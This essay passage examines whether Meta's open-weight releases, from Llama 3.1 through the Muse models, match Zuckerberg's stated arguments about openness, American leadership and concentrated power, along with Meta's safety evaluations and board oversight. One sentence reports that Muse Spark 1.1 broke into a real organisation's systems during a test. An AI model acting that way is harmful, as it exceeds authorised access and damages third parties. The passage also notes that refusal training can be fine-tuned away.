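Zuckerberg had made both parts of the new argument before the military offer. In April 2024 he told Patel he hoped a good open source AI would become the standard, and in his open letter that July he warned that closed models would put the United States at a disadvantage. Clegg combined the two on 4 November. Zuckerberg did not bring up an American standard when he discussed AI with Rogan on 10 January 2025, but he did on the earnings call on 29 January. DeepSeek released R1 and Trump took office on 20 January, between those two appearances.

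The report about ChatBIT came out in November, so it can't explain a letter from July. Clegg wrote the day before the US election and more than two months before R1 was released, so Meta can't have got the idea from Trump's victory or from R1.

These causes may still explain why Zuckerberg took up the argument. DeepSeek is the only one he named himself. He told the analyst that the recent news had "only strengthened our conviction", which suggests that he already held the view and now had a better reason to state it, and the timing is consistent with that.

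The evidence for Trump's influence is circumstantial. On the same call, Zuckerberg praised an administration that "prioritizes American technology winning". Fortune (2025) reported around the same time that Meta would pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. When Patel asked whether this was the cost of doing business, Zuckerberg said an American company should try to work well with whoever is in government, and that Meta had offered to support earlier administrations too. An argument about national advantage would please the new administration, but that does not prove he made it for that reason.

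Meta's commercial position probably mattered more than either explanation suggests. While Llama was the only strong open model, any argument for open models was also an argument for Llama. That changed with DeepSeek, whose weights also let outsiders look for flaws, give defenders a capable model and keep American companies from monopolising AI. Of all Zuckerberg's reasons, only the national one favours Llama over DeepSeek. This commercial explanation is inferred from the timing and from Meta's interests, and Zuckerberg has never stated it.

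The military offer looks more like another result of the same pressures than a cause of the new argument. Some politicians wanted to restrict open models, and Meta wanted Washington to see them as an American asset. Offering Llama to the armed forces and calling for an American standard both served Meta's purpose.

### Access for everyone and a lead for America

Zuckerberg now has two accounts of what makes the world safe. In one, everybody has strong AI, so nobody can dominate anyone else. In the other, the United States stays ahead of its rivals. If a Chinese company publishes a model better than Llama, that is good news on the first account, because everyone's AI improves, but a setback on the second. Zuckerberg seemed to have both in mind when he told Patel that the arrival of so many good open models was "positive in some ways, negative in others, but overall good".

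His best attempt to reconcile them is in Meta's August 2026 essay. He argues that America will lead by distributing its AI as widely as possible, because systems used by billions of people will spread American values and bring in American revenue. He usually has in mind a short lead, perhaps a couple of months, with some extra time for the government to secure critical systems. A lead that short might give defenders time to prepare without letting America dominate anyone.

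This works fairly well while progress is steady, but much less well if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because two months could then be a decisive advantage. Zuckerberg told Patel that he generally disagreed with predictions of such rapid progress, since data centres and power supplies take time to build. He accepts in his essay, however, that a self-improving system could in theory outstrip everyone else. His plan also requires everyone outside the United States to trust the American government, although giving AI to everybody was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

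The essay has a similar difficulty with values. Zuckerberg writes that no single system can suit everyone, and that an agent should share its user's goals rather than its maker's. He also wants the world's leading systems to "encode our values". These positions are compatible if the American value he most wants to spread is letting people choose for themselves, and he does write of encoding "individual empowerment". But an agent that fully followed its user's values would serve a Communist Party official as faithfully as anyone else, so it is hard to see how its American origin would protect democracy.

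Another problem is that wide access does not require open weights. Meta can offer a closed model to billions of people, refuse to serve the Chinese military, and keep the weights from its rivals. That would combine access with an American lead better than an open release could, although users would have to trust Meta. According to Fortune, Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that a year later he said in an interview that "it's not that everything we do is open source either".

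When the two aims conflict, he does not always choose the same one. He supports export controls on chips, which put the American lead first, but opposes restrictions on Chinese open models, even though those models compete with Meta's. In the essay, he writes that such restrictions would leave Americans with worse AI and "centralize AI rather than putting more power in people's hands".

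## Whether Meta's releases followed its arguments

Zuckerberg was frank about how openness could benefit Meta. In April 2024 he told Patel he hoped that outsiders would make Llama cheaper to run and that openness would free Meta from gatekeepers like Apple. Lower running costs mattered especially to Meta because it serves so many people that it probably uses more of its computing power to run models, relative to training them, than most other developers do. Outsiders could also do work that Meta hadn't yet done. For instance, Zuckerberg wanted versions of Llama with two billion weights or fewer and thought the community might make them.

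Meta lost fairly little by giving Llama away, because rivals had comparable models and Meta earned its money from advertising. Zuckerberg also told Patel that Meta published plenty of its software but not the code for Instagram, which was its product. In his open letter that July, he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's. By the same reasoning, publishing its best model would become expensive if Meta started selling access.

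### Telling motive from pretext

The soundness of Zuckerberg's arguments depends on their premises, whatever Meta gains from them. A company that makes smoke alarms also profits from saying that they save lives, and the claim is true. Zuckerberg's motives matter more for predicting what Meta will do when safety and profit conflict, and for deciding how far to trust safety claims that only Meta can check.

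The Llama releases up to 2024 are weak evidence of Zuckerberg's motives, because his safety arguments and Meta's business interests both favoured publication. Stronger evidence would be Meta publishing a model it could have sold at a high price, or withholding one for safety reasons when publishing it would have been profitable. It would also count in Meta's favour if it set a rule about risk in advance and followed it when that was inconvenient. If the reasons changed whenever Meta's business interests did, they would look more like a pretext.

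Zuckerberg had never promised to publish every model, and in April 2024 he had made an exception for any that seemed too dangerous, so a closed model would not in itself break a promise.

### From the July 2025 letter to Muse Spark

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that each person directs towards their own goals. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less (*Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025).

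Zuckerberg told investors the same day that his thinking had not really changed. But he also raised a concern unrelated to safety: some models were getting too big for most outsiders to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

Meta was rebuilding its AI work at the time. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. In June Meta had spent $14.3 billion on 49 per cent of Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, and made its cofounder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Having just spent this much to catch up, Meta had a strong commercial reason to keep the results to itself.

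Meta released the new team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals charge for, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Wang later told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology (Telecomlive, *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). He said other laboratories were running into the same problem.

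This is the best evidence that safety affected one of Meta's decisions. Wang named a specific danger in the area where Patel had pressed Zuckerberg hardest, and it fits the exception Zuckerberg had described two years earlier. It also implies that Meta did not trust stronger defenders to contain the biological risk from an open Muse Spark. But a company worried only about its competitors would also have kept the model closed, so the decision alone does not show why Meta made it.

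### The essay and Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay on AI and power, on 10 August 2026. He told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that he published it then because Meta believed it was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to understand his values first.

On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that it had distilled from Muse Spark to run on a personal computer. The model came under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that, unlike Llama's, doesn't limit the size of the companies that can use it. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta published those weights 66 days later.

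Zuckerberg presented the return to open models as a way to empower people and prevent centralisation. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* offers a commercial explanation: the cost of running AI had surged, and companies wanted control of their models. The explanations are compatible, since companies that want control share Zuckerberg's complaint about closed providers.

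Glimmer fits the argument about scrutiny, because anyone can study it in detail. It does much less to counter concentrated power, because a model that runs on a laptop won't restrain a laboratory with a far stronger one. Meta also gave up little by publishing it, because it had better models to sell.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

In September Zuckerberg told Heath's podcast that some labs were "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them". He called this "quite dangerous", The Next Web reports. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3 and had not decided whether to publish the model's weights.

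On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models. Developers can buy access to Muse Wonder through Meta's API, while Muse Wonder Full is for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) placed them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

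At the launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Three days later, Wang told Bloomberg that because of "both safety and capabilities" Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", though it would keep releasing good open ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

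The weaker model was Muse Spark Open, which Meta released that day. It has 816 billion weights but uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the reason for the release as "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model. That capacity weakens Zuckerberg's 2025 point that the largest models are too big for outsiders to use, at least for models of this size.

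| Release | Meta's strongest released model at the time? | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Yes | Open at launch |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Yes | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | Yes | Closed at launch; Meta opened a version in October |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | No | Open at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | Yes | Closed |
| Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | Yes | Closed |

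Since Meta began the Muse line, it has published weights only for models weaker than the best one it offers. Wang's rule describes this pattern well, but it depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own models. It would have kept the largest Llama 3.1 closed in 2024, although Zuckerberg thought that model was safe to publish. A safety rule would more naturally depend on a model's capabilities, or on how much they exceed those of other open models.

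Wang's rule can reasonably be defended on safety grounds, because a company's strongest model is usually its most dangerous, and keeping open releases a step behind it gives people time to prepare. Muse Spark Open came out after stronger Chinese open models, so it probably added little to the risk. But the rule also protects the models Meta sells, and Wang's word "capabilities" could mean dangerous abilities or commercially valuable ones. Unlike with Muse Spark, he named no particular danger in Muse Wonder.

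By then Meta was selling access to AI models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. From his earlier reasoning, one would expect Meta to start keeping its best weights private, and it has. The commercial explanation for the October decision is therefore fairly strong, though this doesn't show that Wang's safety concern was insincere.

Constantin also points to the EU's AI Act, which exempts free and open models from some of the documentation that developers must give regulators, unless the models pose systemic risks. That exemption might help explain Glimmer's release, but it is a weaker explanation for Muse Spark Open, which has a more restrictive licence.

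Under that licence, companies with revenue above a certain limit need a separate agreement with Meta to sell the model as a hosted service. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives the limit as $20 million over 12 months, while Lambert gives it as $20 million a month. The licence also forbids military use and requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Developers can still adapt the model or build it into their own software for free, and Meta cannot take their copies back.

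Lambert adds that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train other models. Meta's licence may therefore restrict distillation, which Zuckerberg had defended in his essay two months earlier.

### Muse Wonder and the four arguments

In its post on Muse Spark Open, Meta still maintains that open-weight releases help advance safety work. But if public scrutiny makes models safer, it would be most useful for Muse Wonder, whose flaws could do the most harm. Outsiders can attack that model through Meta's paid interface, but they cannot study its internal activity. Zuckerberg could answer that his 2023 argument covered only models far from superintelligence. He would then have to say that Muse Wonder is too close to superintelligence for the argument to apply, which neither he nor Wang has said clearly.

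The argument about defenders fits Meta's decision better. If the strongest model is closed and a weaker one is open, a hospital can pay for better AI than a criminal can download and alter. Criminals can try to buy access too, but Meta can cut them off. This policy is reasonable, but Zuckerberg described a different one to Patel, in which everyone upgrades together.

Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder's weights private is hardest to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument about espionage. He argued that Chinese spies would steal any closed model, so keeping the weights private would mainly hurt American startups and universities. Meta evidently expects secrecy to offer some protection, if only against competitors and criminals who are less capable of theft than a state.

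Keeping Muse Wonder closed is also hard to reconcile with the newer argument for American leadership. Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American, but Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Had Meta released Muse Wonder instead, an American model would almost certainly have taken the lead. Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He apparently wants American models to be widely used, but does not want the best ones released.

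Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power is the most important test, because he centred his essay on it. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if a laboratory "rationalizes this activity" as responsible. Two months later, Wang gave safety as a reason for withholding Muse Wonder's weights.

Meta could answer that it sells access to Muse Wonder, so it is not keeping the model for itself. This is a fair reading of the essay and of the podcast, where Zuckerberg complained about models that laboratories don't release at all. Meta also moved quickly, putting Muse Wonder on sale about two months after Zuckerberg said much stronger models were very close. By this standard, Meta has done roughly what he asked of other laboratories.

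But OpenAI and Anthropic sell access too, so this answer leaves little of the contrast Zuckerberg draws in the essay with other laboratories. Meta also now has the same control over anyone who builds on Muse Wonder that he had complained about in other closed providers, which gives up much of what he valued in open weights. Access that a company can withdraw is weak protection if the danger is that nobody can check a powerful company.

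Access is also narrower than the essay suggests, at least for now. Zuckerberg promised free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, but subscribers to Meta's Muse app will get Muse Wonder first. Meta says it will later use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for all the app's users. That would spread some of the benefits, but Meta and its paying customers would still have the strongest AI.

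### Published safety tests and the board

Meta published a fairly detailed safety assessment of Muse Glimmer in its model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces. Glimmer was too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under Meta's framework for advanced models, but Meta assessed it anyway and put its biological and chemical risk at moderate or lower. In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, Meta had said it would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

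Meta compared Glimmer with two open models of similar size and with the much larger Kimi K3. On a virology test, Glimmer scored 37 per cent, Google's Gemma 4 scored 43.5 and Kimi K3 scored 48. On questions about laboratory protocols, Glimmer scored 80.2 per cent, higher than both models of its size and close to Kimi K3's 81.9. Meta concluded that Glimmer was about as capable as its peers and unlikely to enable new threats. That conclusion is reasonable for a small model, although comparisons with other open models show little about how the risk grows over many releases.

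Meta only inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control, reasoning that Glimmer was weaker than the first Muse Spark, which Meta had rated moderate or lower in both areas. This is reasonable if the earlier rating was right. But a slightly later version, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into a real organisation's systems during a test. The target was poorly protected, so the incident doesn't refute the earlier rating, but it is a good reason to want to see the evidence for that rating.

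The evidence for Muse Spark Open matters more, because it is a much stronger model from the family that had raised concerns about biology. Meta reported that the model met the framework's thresholds and gave detailed results in a model card. Meta had also given it extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without the filters that Meta runs on its own services. Lambert thinks the model was probably Muse Spark 1.2, performing slightly worse because of the extra training.

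Meta doesn't explain in its announcement what had changed since April, when it kept Muse Spark closed. The risk may have fallen because Meta improved the model's training, or because other open models had caught up. If Meta relied mainly on teaching the model to refuse, Patel's 2024 objection still applies, since users can fine-tune refusals away. A full evaluation report might settle this, but when Meta released the weights it said only that the report would be "available soon". Outsiders therefore could not use the report to object before the release, which cannot be reversed.

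Zuckerberg also promised oversight by Meta's independent directors. Under the plan in Meta's August essay, they would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar and thought an industry-wide version would help.

Requiring directors to approve the criteria is an improvement because it makes them harder for Meta to weaken quietly. It is still a limited check on Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who disagree with him. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention a board review, so it is unclear what part, if any, the directors played in that release.

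The board's new role is also aimed at only one of the dangers Zuckerberg describes, unsafe releases. He did not give the directors the power to make Meta release a model. If Meta built a superintelligence and kept it for its own use, the directors would have no release to review.
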